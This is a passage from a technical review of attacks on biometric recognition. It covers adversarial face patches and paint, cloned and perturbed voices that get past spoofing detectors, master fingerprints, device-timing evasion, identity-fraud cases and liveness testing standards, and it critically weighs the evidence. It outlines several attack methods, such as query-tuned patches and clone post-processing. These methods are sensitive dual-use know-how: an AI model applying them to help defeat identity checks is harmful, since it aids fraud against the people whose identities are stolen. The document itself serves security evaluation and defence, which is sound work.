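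Make-up draws less attention than a patterned mask but is harder to prepare. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a lipstick-based impersonation method that needs photographs of both the attacker and the target, and a separate optimisation for each attacker. More recent attackers have worn 3D-printed pieces with an adversarial shape and texture, or used a projector to cast a pattern onto the face. The printed pieces transfer better to unknown models and can get past some anti-spoofing software, but they have to fit the wearer precisely. The projector needs controlled lighting.

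### A forehead patch tuned by queries

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 put recent versions of these ideas in front of a camera. All three tested obfuscation.

Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a grey, symmetrical patch for the forehead without looking inside any model. Their program started with a blank patch, made 32 copies, and added a random soft-edged blob to each. It kept the copy that most lowered ArcFace's similarity scores, then repeated the process. The search took between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure service allows paying customers ten requests a second by default, and at that speed 10,000 queries take about 17 minutes.

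They first pasted the patch digitally onto photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Similarity fell below the threshold for 80.7% of pairs on ArcFace and for 86.4% on FaceNet, which was not queried during the search. They then filmed ten people wearing the printed patch. Each person walked towards the camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once in daylight, turning their head by up to 15 degrees. The software compared each frame with ten reference pictures of every participant and with a large database of strangers. ArcFace misidentified 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the database, and FaceNet misidentified 92% to 99%.

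The attack unexpectedly did better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, the model it was made for, probably because FaceNet performs poorly when anything covers the forehead. In the digital test, a plain grey rectangle defeated FaceNet in 15.9% of pairs and ArcFace in 2.3%. An unoptimised picture of somebody else's forehead defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of pairs and ArcFace in 5.7%. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from covering the forehead with skin-like texture. The ArcFace result is better evidence that the optimised pattern itself has an effect, but the search had tuned the pattern on ArcFace's own scores.

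Kaznacheev and colleagues give no error rates for the people they filmed with a bare forehead or a plain covering on it. They also write in their limitations that they tested only under controlled indoor conditions, which contradicts their daylight results. The error rates they do report are per frame. If a watchlist camera needed just one correct frame out of five, and the frames were independent, a person whom ArcFace misidentified in 63.4% of frames would escape identification only about 10% of the time.

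### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the patch on a smartphone held near the attacker's mouth. A bright screen isn't limited to the colours a printer can reproduce, and the attacker can change the pattern in seconds. The researchers optimised each patch against three surrogate models at once (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace), reasoning that a pattern that fools all three is more likely to fool a fourth.

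The target was an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera whose software the researchers could not inspect. For each method, five volunteers each received five personal patches and tried each patch five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. With the new method, the camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials, or 56% when the optimisation included the smoothness penalty. With three earlier methods, displayed on the same phone, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials.

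This is the most realistic target of the three experiments, because the researchers attacked a finished product and not a model on their own computer. They also report that the system still recognised the person when shown a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, although they give no rates for these controls. The main weakness is the small sample, since the 125 trials come from only five people and the difference between 48% and 56% is ten trials. Holding a phone over one's mouth would also look strange to a guard, but many door cameras have no guard.

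### Paint on twenty faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their face. They restricted the search to stripes and chevrons, defined by their width, angle and colours, and used gradients to find versions that lowered a person's similarity to their own photographs. Applying the paint took five to ten minutes.

They photographed 20 people without paint and with three patterns: a random one, the best optimised chevrons, and optimised stripes limited to a set list of colours. People posed in five positions at two distances, and those who normally wore glasses posed with and without them, for a total of 1,120 photographs. Ten models then judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person.

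Without paint, the models were right 99.5% of the time on average. The random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, the restricted stripes to 82.8% and the chevrons to 80.2%. About five points of the drop with the chevrons came from having paint on the face, and about fifteen more came from optimisation. Accuracy with the chevrons also varied widely between models. Two versions of FaceNet fell to 48.7% and 55.3%, while five of the ten models stayed above 90%.

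Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues simulated the make-up by asking an image generator to add the patterns to photographs. In the simulation, the same chevrons cut average accuracy to 26.2%. TransFace, the model on which they had optimised the chevrons, recognised 49.7% of the simulated faces and 90.7% of the painted ones. The simulation was useless for estimating the success rate, but it ranked the three patterns in the right order, so it may help a tester choose which ones to paint.

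The test probably made the attack look weaker than it would be elsewhere, because the lighting was good and consistent and the researchers chose the thresholds that best separated the unpainted photographs. A stricter threshold would have helped the painted participants avoid a match. Several participants reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, which fits this explanation, but nobody counted the attempts.

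### Tests on commercial services

Apart from the unnamed camera, most tests on commercial systems have used online services that compare image files. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a Chinese service that returned the three most likely names with a confidence score for each. They trained it to recognise ten people and pasted digital glasses onto photographs. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The result shows that an attacker can learn from a service's scores. It doesn't show that the glasses would work when worn, because the team never printed them.

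Ten years later, Leonenkova and colleagues also tested their phone patches on Face++. Their two methods lowered the similarity score to 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier methods. They report no threshold for these scores, so we can't tell whether any attack would have changed a decision.

Paik and Hwang attacked Amazon's CompareFaces service without knowing what the victim looked like. They built "MasterFaces", artificial faces, each of which the model rates as similar to many people. Faces are spread unevenly through the model's vector space, so a face placed in a crowded region will match more strangers than one picked at random.

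The service returns only similarity scores, but they needed the vectors to find the crowded regions. The scores between enough pairs of photographs determine how all the vectors lie relative to one another. Only the rotation of the whole arrangement remains unknown, and rotation does not change any similarity. They could therefore choose a small set of points that covered as many faces as possible and reconstruct a face image for each. This cost about $100 in fees.

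At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five ordinary photographs of strangers matched 0.049% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, while five MasterFaces matched 0.143%. With thirty of each, the figures were 0.294% and 0.817%. An attacker who tried five MasterFaces on each of 1,000 accounts could expect about 1.4 matches, compared with about 0.5 using ordinary photographs. The risk to any single person is small, but an operator who calculates it from the false match rate alone would underestimate it by a factor of about three. Paik and Hwang submitted image files directly and attacked no deployed system, so an attacker would still have to get each face past a camera.

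Their results also show that white-box figures can be badly misleading. Five MasterFaces made for an open-source model matched 0.322% of people on that model. On Amazon's service, they matched only 0.039% of the same people, slightly fewer than photographs of strangers did. Quoting the first figure as the risk to an Amazon customer would have overstated it by a factor of eight. On a second set of faces, the MasterFaces matched 0.189% on Amazon's service, compared with 0.055% for the strangers' photographs, so the attack did transfer, but unreliably.

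### How a test can mislead

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a sheet of glass at an angle in front of a camera so that it reflected another person's face from a tablet onto the attacker's. This optical trick comes from the Victorian stage and does not require computing a pattern. They report that it defeats face matching and liveness checks together.

The "attackers" were photographs of 100 people, shown on a laptop screen. A working liveness check should reject such photographs, but the three checks in the experiment accepted 90% to 95% of them without any reflection. With the reflection, two of the three accepted fewer. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the experiment about whether the trick would get a living person past a working liveness check.

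The matching results depend on very loose thresholds. Fitzsimmons and Czajka allowed false match rates of 5% and 1%, which are 500 and 100 times the maximum that NIST sets for logins. At 5%, ArcFace accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody else, but it matched only 6.73% to the person in the reflection and most of the rest to a third person uninvolved in the attack. At 1%, ArcFace matched none to the person in the reflection, while another model, buffalo_l, still matched 7.26%. The attack therefore has some effect, but nobody has shown that it works at a threshold a bank would use.

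Testing only a few volunteers also leaves the attack's success rate uncertain. If an attack works for all three people who try it, it might still work for only 37% of the population, because at that rate three successes in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). That percentage of the population rises to 55% if the attack works for five out of five people, and to 86% for twenty out of twenty. Taking more photographs of the same three people does not help, because success depends heavily on who is wearing the glasses and whom they are trying to imitate, as the eyeglass experiment showed.

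*FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, suggests varying four things: the form of the perturbation (pixels or accessories), what the attacker knows about the training data and the network, the attacker's goal, and whether each attacker gets a personal pattern or all share one. Testing every combination shows which assumption a high success rate depends on. For example, if the success rate falls sharply when the attacker doesn't know the network, keeping the model secret offers some protection.

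To inform a decision about a particular product, the tester should use the operator's threshold and attempt limit, and leave the liveness check on. Each volunteer should also try a plain object of the same size and shape as the adversarial one, such as unpatterned glasses or a blank patch. Otherwise, the tester can't separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the face.

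### Cloaking photographs for privacy

People can also use these methods to avoid surveillance. Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed their face paint for events such as legal protests. They concede that covering the face would be simpler and protect anonymity better, but see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to photographs before their owner posts them online. If a company then uses these "cloaked" pictures to build a recognition system, the system learns a misleading version of the person's face and fails to match it with a new, unaltered photograph. This is a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack. Fawkes launched in 2020, and by May 2022 people had downloaded version 1.0 more than 840,000 times. A similar tool, LowKey, makes more visible changes.

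Tests of Fawkes on recognition software have had mixed results, and its protection weakens when a company also has uncloaked pictures of the same person. If a company holds ten photographs of someone and each independently has a 90% chance of being cloaked, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that the company has at least one uncloaked picture to match against. Most people have older photographs online, and they can't cloak the ones that friends, employers or strangers post. Wei and colleagues write that with digital methods in general, the camera first records an identifiable face, and that these methods remain the most vulnerable to re-identification.

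Users also can't rely on a cloak applied to a photograph today to protect them for years. Once a company has copied the photograph, the user can't change that copy, but the company can retrain its model, or wait for a better one, and run the old picture through it again. Someone who paints their face can switch to a new pattern when the old one stops working.

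## Testing voice, fingerprint and device recognition

Speaker verification works much like one-to-one face matching, except that the network computes its vectors from recordings of speech. The system compares a caller's vector with the one from the customer's enrolment recordings and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. Some systems use a fixed phrase, while others prompt the caller with a random one and check the words with speech-to-text software.

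Attackers can submit replayed, cloned or adversarial audio. Replayed audio is a recording of the real customer, and cloned audio is new speech that software generates in the customer's voice. To make adversarial audio, an attacker can take anyone's speech and add a perturbation that moves its vector towards the customer's, while a human listener still hears the original speaker. Human impersonation without software achieves little. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites a test in which professional impersonators raised the false match rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

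Asking the speaker to say a random phrase stops simple replays and leaves an attacker only seconds to prepare a perturbation. Operators can add a spoofing detector to guard against voice clones. This second model tries to tell human speech from synthetic speech.

### Attacks that learn from the score

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced FakeBob, the best-known black-box attack on speaker recognition, designed for systems that return similarity scores. At each step, the attacker makes 50 copies of a recording, adds slightly different random noise to each, and submits them all. The attacker uses the scores to see which noises helped and estimates the gradient from a weighted average of the noises. The attacker then takes a small step, as in projected gradient descent, and repeats. Because the system's threshold is secret, FakeBob first estimates it by raising the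 score in stages until the system accepts a recording.

The FakeBob attack succeeded in 99% of attempts on two open-source verification systems, after an average of about 4,200 queries on one and 1,950 on the other. But Chen and colleagues had set the thresholds so that the systems accepted about one in ten ordinary impostors, roughly 1,000 times the rate that NIST allows for logins. Their test of Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, is more convincing because that system had a false match rate of 0.15%. All 100 attacks on it succeeded, after an average of no more than 2,500 queries.

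FakeBob needs so many queries because it searches through raw audio, which can have 16,000 values per second, and most changes to those values barely affect the speaker vector. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, trained a network that turns speaker vectors back into speech, so that the attacker can search among voices instead. They tested this search on five open-source models at two thresholds, the looser of which made false matches and false non-matches equally common. A search through raw audio took an average of 6,300 queries at the looser threshold and 13,600 at the stricter one, while the new search took about 300 and 800. Both methods eventually succeeded against all 100 target voices on every model.

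A faster version needs only 50 queries and no recording of the victim. The attacker submits 50 recordings whose vectors they have computed on their own surrogate model. Each score roughly measures how close the victim's vector is to one of these vectors, and the attacker combines the scores to reconstruct part of the victim's vector. The network then turns the reconstruction into speech. Depending on the model, this single recording passed as the victim's voice for 62% to 92% of victims at the looser threshold and 17% to 60% at the stricter one.

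Fifty queries is about as many failed attempts as NIST allows before a system must disable the biometric. The attacker still needs the scores. Hwang and colleagues argue that many systems expose them, because some cloud services return scores by design and an app may receive one even if it only displays "accepted" or "rejected". Someone who controls the phone can also read scores from its memory if the comparison runs there.

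### From a wire to a loudspeaker

All these attacks sent audio files straight to the software. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes over-the-air attacks, in which the attacker plays the sound aloud and the system's microphone re-records it. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort the perturbation. One white-box attack in the survey of voice threats succeeded 98% of the time on files but 50% of the time over the air.

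Chen and colleagues compensated by making the perturbation much stronger. Against one open-source identification system, the speech had about 1,400 times the power of the perturbation in their digital attack, but only about six times in the over-the-air version. Listeners judged 85% of the recordings that worked over the air to be noisy, compared with 11% of ordinary recordings.

At one metre in a quiet room, every recording fooled that system. The success rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. The system also rejected 32% of genuine speakers at eight metres, so an operator would probably not use it at that range.

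Microsoft's Azure service returned no numerical scores, so Chen and colleagues prepared their recordings on a surrogate model. When submitted as files, 26% of these recordings fooled Azure's identification service. The researchers then played only the successful ones through a loudspeaker, and 70% of those still worked. An attacker who plays an untested recording through a loudspeaker would therefore succeed about 18% of the time (0.26 × 0.70).

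Azure's verification service was much harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report a 10% success rate, counting only those ten, but the rate across all 200 recordings was 0.5%.

### Getting a clone past a spoofing detector

An attacker with recordings of the victim can clone the victim's voice and then alter the clone to fool the spoofing detector. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner selected 474 clones for quality by listening to them. Amazon's Voice ID service, which had no spoofing detector at the time, accepted 69% of these clones. The 14 academic detectors they tested let through only 2% to 4%.

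The researchers suspected that the detectors relied on incidental differences between recordings and synthetic speech. For example, a real recording usually starts and ends with breathing and faint microphone noise, while a clone may start and end with near silence. They replaced the silence at each end of a clone with silence from a genuine recording, shortened unnatural gaps between words, added a slight echo, and amplified the middle frequencies. They also replaced machine noise with random noise and added a small perturbation computed on a surrogate speaker model. The process takes about four seconds and requires no queries to the target.

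After these changes, the detectors let through 11.6% to 65.8% of the clones. Voice ID still accepted 65% of the altered clones, so the changes had done little to reduce their likeness to the real voices. Over a real telephone connection, the strongest detector let through 6.0% of altered clones, up from 1.5% of unaltered ones, and seven others let through 22% to 57% of altered clones.

Kassis and Hengartner also calculated the chance of getting past a speaker verifier, a detector and a speech-to-text check within six attempts, which ranged from 9.6% to 99.3% depending on the combination. (Their text gives the lowest figure as 15.55%, but their full results include lower ones.) These calculations use single-attempt rates and assume that attempts are independent. For Voice ID with the strongest detector, a 3% chance per attempt becomes 16.5% over six, but it would stay at 3% if success depended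 entirely on which customer the attacker cloned.

In *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, Kamel and Sood (2025) altered each voice clone with a program that silences or smooths randomly chosen quiet parts of the sound, submits the result, and adjusts its settings based on the target system's response. Clones from a recent speech generator got past combinations of a verifier and a detector in 66.5% to 100% of cases, and older clones from a 2019 dataset did so in 30% to 97%. The same combination had the lowest rate in both tests. Kamel and Sood suggest that changes strong enough to fool its detector also made the clone less like the victim's voice.

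These rates are based on up to 300 submissions per clone, 100 for each of three ways of altering the sound. Kamel and Sood compare them with rates of 10% to 14% for Kassis and Hengartner's method, which uses no feedback from the target, so the comparison favours Kamel and Sood's method. To estimate the risk at a bank that locks an account after five failures, a tester would need to know how many clones passed within the first five submissions.

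### Fingerprints that match many people

Many phones have a fingerprint sensor too small to capture a whole fingertip. At enrolment, the phone stores several partial prints of the finger and later accepts any print that matches one of them. This makes a false match more likely, because a partial print has less detail to distinguish it from a stranger's and each stored print gives an impostor another chance to match.

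A master fingerprint, a real or synthetic print that matches unusually many people, exploits both weaknesses. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a network to generate realistic partial prints from lists of 100 numbers. A search program then varied the numbers, gave each image to VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, and favoured the images that matched the most people. Each search ran for three days. The attacker optimises a master print to make the matcher err, but unlike most adversarial examples, it does not start from a genuine input.

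They tested the finished prints on 360 people whose prints were not used in the search, each with 12 stored partial prints. In *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022), Charity, Memon and colleagues used the same data and a newer version of VeriFinger to build sets of up to ten prints, choosing each new print to match people the earlier ones had missed. The table shows the share of people matched. The values in the ordinary-print column are calculated by treating the 12 comparisons as independent.

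| False match rate per comparison | One ordinary print | One master print (Bontrager and colleagues) | Best set of up to ten (Charity and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 40.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The threshold affects the success rate more than the number of prints does. Tightening the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the single print's success rate by a factor of 20. At the tighter setting, the print matched only four of the 360 people, so its true success rate could easily be half or double the measured one.

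The prints transferred poorly to other matchers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a print optimised for VeriFinger matched 2.8% of people on one other system and 3.6% on another. At 0.01%, it matched nobody on the first and 0.8% on the second.

*PrintListener* (2024) describes a way to infer features of a victim's fingerprint from the sound of their finger rubbing against a surface, and then use those features to choose a print more likely to match. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded within five attempts for 49% to 54% of users, depending on whether their prints were loops or whorls. It succeeded less often at stricter settings, and much less often against complete fingerprints.

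### One print against many users

At a false match rate of 0.01%, a thief who uses the single master print on one stolen phone has about a 1.1% chance of unlocking it. Presenting the same print five times barely improves that chance, because a print that fails to match someone's stored prints once will probably fail again.

An attacker who doesn't need to unlock a particular phone has much better odds. If they try the print once on each of 100 phones, the chance of unlocking at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0111)^100, or about 67%, compared with 11% for an ordinary print. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ten phones are enough for a 92% chance. A system that searches all its users for a match would let the attacker try the print against everyone at once.

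These calculations depend on whether the false match rate applies to a single comparison or a whole attempt. In the experiments, it applies to one comparison between two partial prints. If a manufacturer promises 1 in 10,000 for a whole attempt against 12 stored prints, each comparison must have a rate of about 1 in 120,000. In that case, the bottom row of the table overstates the risk. A tester should ask the manufacturer which rate it means.

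Bontrager et al. and Charity et al. gave images directly to the matching software. Someone attacking a real phone would also have to make a physical fake that reproduces the fingerprint ridges accurately and gets past any liveness check.

### Devices that identify themselves by their traffic

Small manufacturing differences affect a device's timing, so a model can also learn to identify a laptop from the gaps between its network packets. Identification and traffic classification are the same task here, because the model receives measurements of traffic and returns an identity.

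Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle Features of Device Authentication*, attacked three device authentication systems. One uses the gaps between packets, and another uses the probe requests that wireless devices send to look for networks. The third measures how a computer responds over a USB connection, which raises the same problem although it is not network traffic. The attacker owns one registered device, has never seen the victim's measurements, and learns only whether each attempt passed.

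The simpler attack, QuickFuzz, starts with the attacker's own measurements and randomly changes a few of them, by increasing amounts, until the system stops recognising the attacker's device. The altered measurements may resemble those of another device, so the attacker submits them under other devices' identities. A more complex attack uses the system's yes-or-no answers to estimate a gradient. The table shows the share of attacker–victim pairs in which the attacker passed as the victim.

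| System | No attack | QuickFuzz, 100 and 500 queries | Gradient estimate, 100 and 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 0% | 10%, 24% | 3%, 40% |
| Packet gaps | 1% | 12%, 24% | 0%, 6% |
| Probe requests | 0% | 11%, 17% | 25%, 67% |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that 30 to 80 failed attempts are enough to fool these systems reliably. "Reliably" overstates the result, since most pairs still resisted both attacks at 100 queries. The highest figure, 67%, is eight of twelve pairs in a test with only four devices. The gradient attack also needed 500 to 3,000 queries for tuning, which the table doesn't include, while QuickFuzz needed only 5 to 20.

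Successful adversarial examples depended on at most five features, and the attacks did not necessarily exploit the features that best distinguished the devices, so a designer can't find the weak points just by looking for the most informative features. Garcia and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the inputs of systems based on neural networks, and report that this defence reduced the false match rate to 1%.

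All these attacks changed the model's numerical inputs. On a real network, the attacker would have to produce packets with the right timing, and delays along the route would disturb that timing.

### How hard each trait is to alter at the sensor

Voice is probably the easiest of these traits to alter, at least over the telephone. A computer can play the sound directly into the call, so the only obstacles are the phone network's compression and narrow frequency range. Attacking a banking app is harder because the attacker has to bypass the phone's microphone. Kassis and Hengartner assume the attacker uses a modified phone to do this. An attacker who has to use a loudspeaker must get close to the microphone and may need a perturbation that people can hear.

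Changing a device's timing doesn't require a physical object either. Software on the attacker's machine can delay packets, although it can't send one before the data exists. Producing a precise pattern is difficult, and an attacker who gets no useful feedback can't tell whether an attempt failed because of the network or the classifier.

To fool face recognition, an attacker has to wear or hold something, and its effect changes with lighting and pose from frame to frame. But a camera works at a distance and gives the attacker many frames in which to succeed. Fingerprints are the hardest to alter in small steps. A fingerprint sensor reads ridges by contact, so an attacker cannot add a faint pattern to their own finger and gradually adjust it. They have to make a new fake for each print they want to try, and a phone that locks after five failures allows only five attempts.

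## What fraud cases show about attacks on biometric checks

Fraudsters have stolen identities by getting past face checks, but there seems to be no documented case of one using a computed adversarial example. The best-known candidates are two cases that Vassilev and colleagues present as real-world evasion of face recognition. Both involve ID.me, a private company that verifies applicants' identities for US government agencies.

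Applicants photographed their driver's licence and took a selfie, and ID.me's software compared the two faces. According to Reuters' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost* (2021), anyone who failed could show more documents to one of the company's "trusted referees" over video chat. The company also kept the selfies to compare with later ones.

### The 80,000 attempts

In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for state unemployment agencies. Vassilev and colleagues write that people wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed images or videos of other people. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered face that should look right to a person as well as to the software. An attacker can use any of these methods without knowing anything about the matcher.

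The figure counts only the attempts that ID.me caught. It does not measure how many others succeeded, how many people made the attempts, or how many of the attempts used deepfakes. In a document that the American Civil Liberties Union has posted online, ID.me shows some of the masks and claims that each one represents a criminal who would otherwise have been able to commit identity theft. That claim assumes no other control would have stopped them.

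ID.me also had a commercial interest in high estimates of fraud. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* found that its chief executive's estimate of national unemployment fraud, as reported in the press, rose from $100 billion to $400 billion within a few months. He replied that he had never given the lowest figure and that his estimates were consistent. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated the total at $100 billion to $135 billion, which includes all unemployment fraud, not just attacks on face checks.

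### The man in the wig

The other case is better documented. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) reported that prosecutors alleged a New Jersey man, Eric Jaklitsch, wore a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driver's licences. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reported at least 78 false claims, about 68 of which California granted. Vassilev and colleagues describe the case as a $2.5 million scheme.

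The final figures were higher, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a May 2023 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice based on court documents. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Jaklitsch filed at least 180 claims in California, using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. He sought over $7.5 million, and the government lost at least $3.4 million, or roughly $19,000 for each claim he filed. The release mentions that he gave ID.me false information, but it does not mention the wig.

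Vassilev and colleagues write that he used wigs to evade the face recognition system. If so, he probably evaded some part of it other than the one-to-one comparison. Frank on Fraud, a blog about financial crime, reports that he wore a puffy wig and a beard in the photographs he submitted, whatever the victim's age or sex. If the fake licences carried his own picture, the software correctly matched two photographs of the same man, as a perfect matcher would have, and the failure was in the check on the licence.

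This explanation may not cover every claim. ID.me stated that Jaklitsch had both stolen and counterfeit documents, and a stolen licence would show the victim's face. To use one unaltered, he would have needed the face check to wrongly match him to the victim. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that reading a document's chip gives cryptographic assurance, but that many remote checks can't read the chip.

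The wig makes more sense as obfuscation. ID.me runs a second, one-to-many search at enrolment to catch people registering under several names, and Jaklitsch needed to avoid a match in that search. A disguise that lowered the similarity between his selfies would help, as would the patches and face paint that researchers have tested in laboratories, but wearing the same wig every time could increase the similarity. ID.me avoids disclosing how its fraud controls work, so outsiders can't tell whether the search ran on his selfies and failed to match them. The existence of the search was itself controversial. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that US senators had accused the chief executive of making conflicting statements about the company's use of face data, after the company had repeatedly emphasised the difference between one-to-one and one-to-many matching.

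An internal investigation by ID.me eventually identified Jaklitsch, and the company referred the case to law enforcement. It has cited the case to defend its selfie check, arguing that the government would have lost at least $900,000 without the check. But the government lost more than three times that amount with the check in place, though the stored selfies may have helped investigators connect the claims.

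The same man also committed a fraud that seems to have involved no face check. He or his accomplices obtained more than $1.2 million in pandemic loans in the names of businesses that had not authorised the applications. The loan programme required very little documentation. A fraudster who can choose between programmes has no reason to attack a face matcher if another programme pays out without a face check.

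### What phishing pages suggest about attackers' methods

Vassilev and colleagues also cite Apruzzese and colleagues' study of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords and card details. The commercial detector in that study combined several models and sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. The study's 100 adversarial examples came from these pages, and the researchers concluded that the attackers had not used optimisation.

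Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, used a blurry logo on 23, used cropping on 20, left out the company's name on 16 and used masking on three. The full list adds up to 147, so some attackers combined several tricks on one page.

Two researchers inferred these tricks by looking at the pages. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attackers could confirm them, and that the team had no access to the detector to check which change had caused the error. The researchers might have missed a faint, optimised perturbation in a logo. A bigger problem is that analysts would not have received a page if a perturbation had made the detector confidently label it as safe. Yuan and colleagues report that the detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month.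 The study is good evidence that real attackers use simple methods, but much weaker evidence that none of them optimises perturbations.

A phisher must also fool people, as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge screenshots of websites, and found that the real evasive pages were easier to recognise as phishing than ordinary phishing pages. An attacker who degrades a logo to get past the software may therefore lose some intended victims.

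An impersonator has to resemble a chosen victim to pass a face check, whereas a phisher practises a kind of obfuscation, which succeeds if the software doesn't connect the page with the brand it imitates. Blurring and cropping can lower a similarity score, but they will not raise an attacker's similarity to that victim. The easy way for an impersonator to do that is to use a photograph or video of the victim. As long as this works, the impersonator gains little by computing a perturbation, but better liveness checks would make perturbations more attractive.

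An operator can look for such attacks by running a random sample of accepted selfies through a second, unrelated matcher and having a person examine the disagreements. Rejected selfies alone can't show how often attacks succeed. If the check finds no adversarial examples among 3,000 accepted selfies, and the second matcher and reviewers are able to spot them, the operator can be fairly confident that they make up less than 0.1% of all accepted selfies. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

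### What companies catch

Reports of "deepfake fraud" often confuse what an image contains with how it reaches the software. A deepfake is a type of content, while presentation and camera injection are ways of delivering content. An attacker can deliver an optimised perturbation by either method, or add one to a deepfake. Singal (2026) reported in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that researchers at the identity-verification company Persona and the University at Buffalo had published a taxonomy of selfie fraud to give the industry a common vocabulary.

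Persona (2026) analysed slightly more than 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for fraud-related reasons, separating how the selfies were delivered from what they showed.

| Delivery | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

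Even among the injection attacks, about three-quarters used videos of real people. Persona explains that fraudsters trick some people into recording a selfie and pay others who don't fully understand what they are agreeing to. In 2025, it reported that criminal marketplaces were selling packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12. Fraudsters who can buy this material so cheaply have little reason to optimise an attack.

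About 82% of the injection attacks used a virtual camera, software that presents a recording to other programs as if it came from a real camera. The rest came from phones whose owners had removed the manufacturer's restrictions. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear as live camera feeds. Such tools let an attacker use adversarial perturbations too faint to survive printing.

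Persona comes closest to reporting optimised perturbations when it says that the most sophisticated attackers add noise to AI-generated selfies to avoid detection. It doesn't count these cases or say whether the noise is random or computed. Either way, the noise is meant to hide the deepfake from a detector, and the deepfake itself has to pass the matcher.

All these figures describe attacks that failed, and successful attacks may be very different. Suppose Persona's checks miss 1% of presentation attacks and 10% of injection attacks (these rates are invented). Then, besides the 23.3 million presentation attacks and 3.75 million injection attacks it caught, about 235,000 presentation attacks and 417,000 injection attacks would have succeeded. Injection attacks make up 14% of the caught attacks but would make up 64% of the successful ones. Persona also counts every attempt, so a single fraud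 ring with a bot can contribute hundreds of thousands of attempts.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), an independent test of age checks in use on adult websites, found that simple attacks still work on many of them. Ten of the fifteen providers examined offered to estimate a visitor's age from a selfie, and pointing the device's camera at another screen got past five of those ten. Injecting the images on an emulated phone or a modified real one worked better. These systems estimate age without comparing the visitor with an enrolled person, so the result applies to liveness and injection checks but not to face matching.

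### Testing liveness and injection checks

International standards call a liveness check "presentation attack detection", as Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* explains. The standard for testing one is ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory prepares several kinds of fake, such as printed photographs, videos on a screen and silicone masks, and presents each kind many times. It also tests real users. Two error rates describe the liveness check:

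APCER = attacks of one kind accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that kind

BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

The abbreviations stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Laboratories calculate the first separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a laboratory presents ten kinds of fake 100 times each, and the check accepts the silicone mask 40 times and rejects every other kind, the average error is 4%, even though a fraudster with a silicone mask would succeed 40% of the time.

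A check that stops all 150 attacks in a test could still have a true error rate of 2%, because a check with that rate would stop all 150 about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the types of fake that the laboratory tried, so a low APCER for photographs and videos is no evidence that the check would stop adversarial glasses.

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures how often an attack passes both the liveness check and the matcher, so it is the relevant rate for judging the risk of account takeover. If the liveness check accepts 10% of printed photographs and the matcher accepts 90% of those as the victim, the IAPAR for photographs is 9%. That would miss the target of under 7% that NIST recommends for logins.

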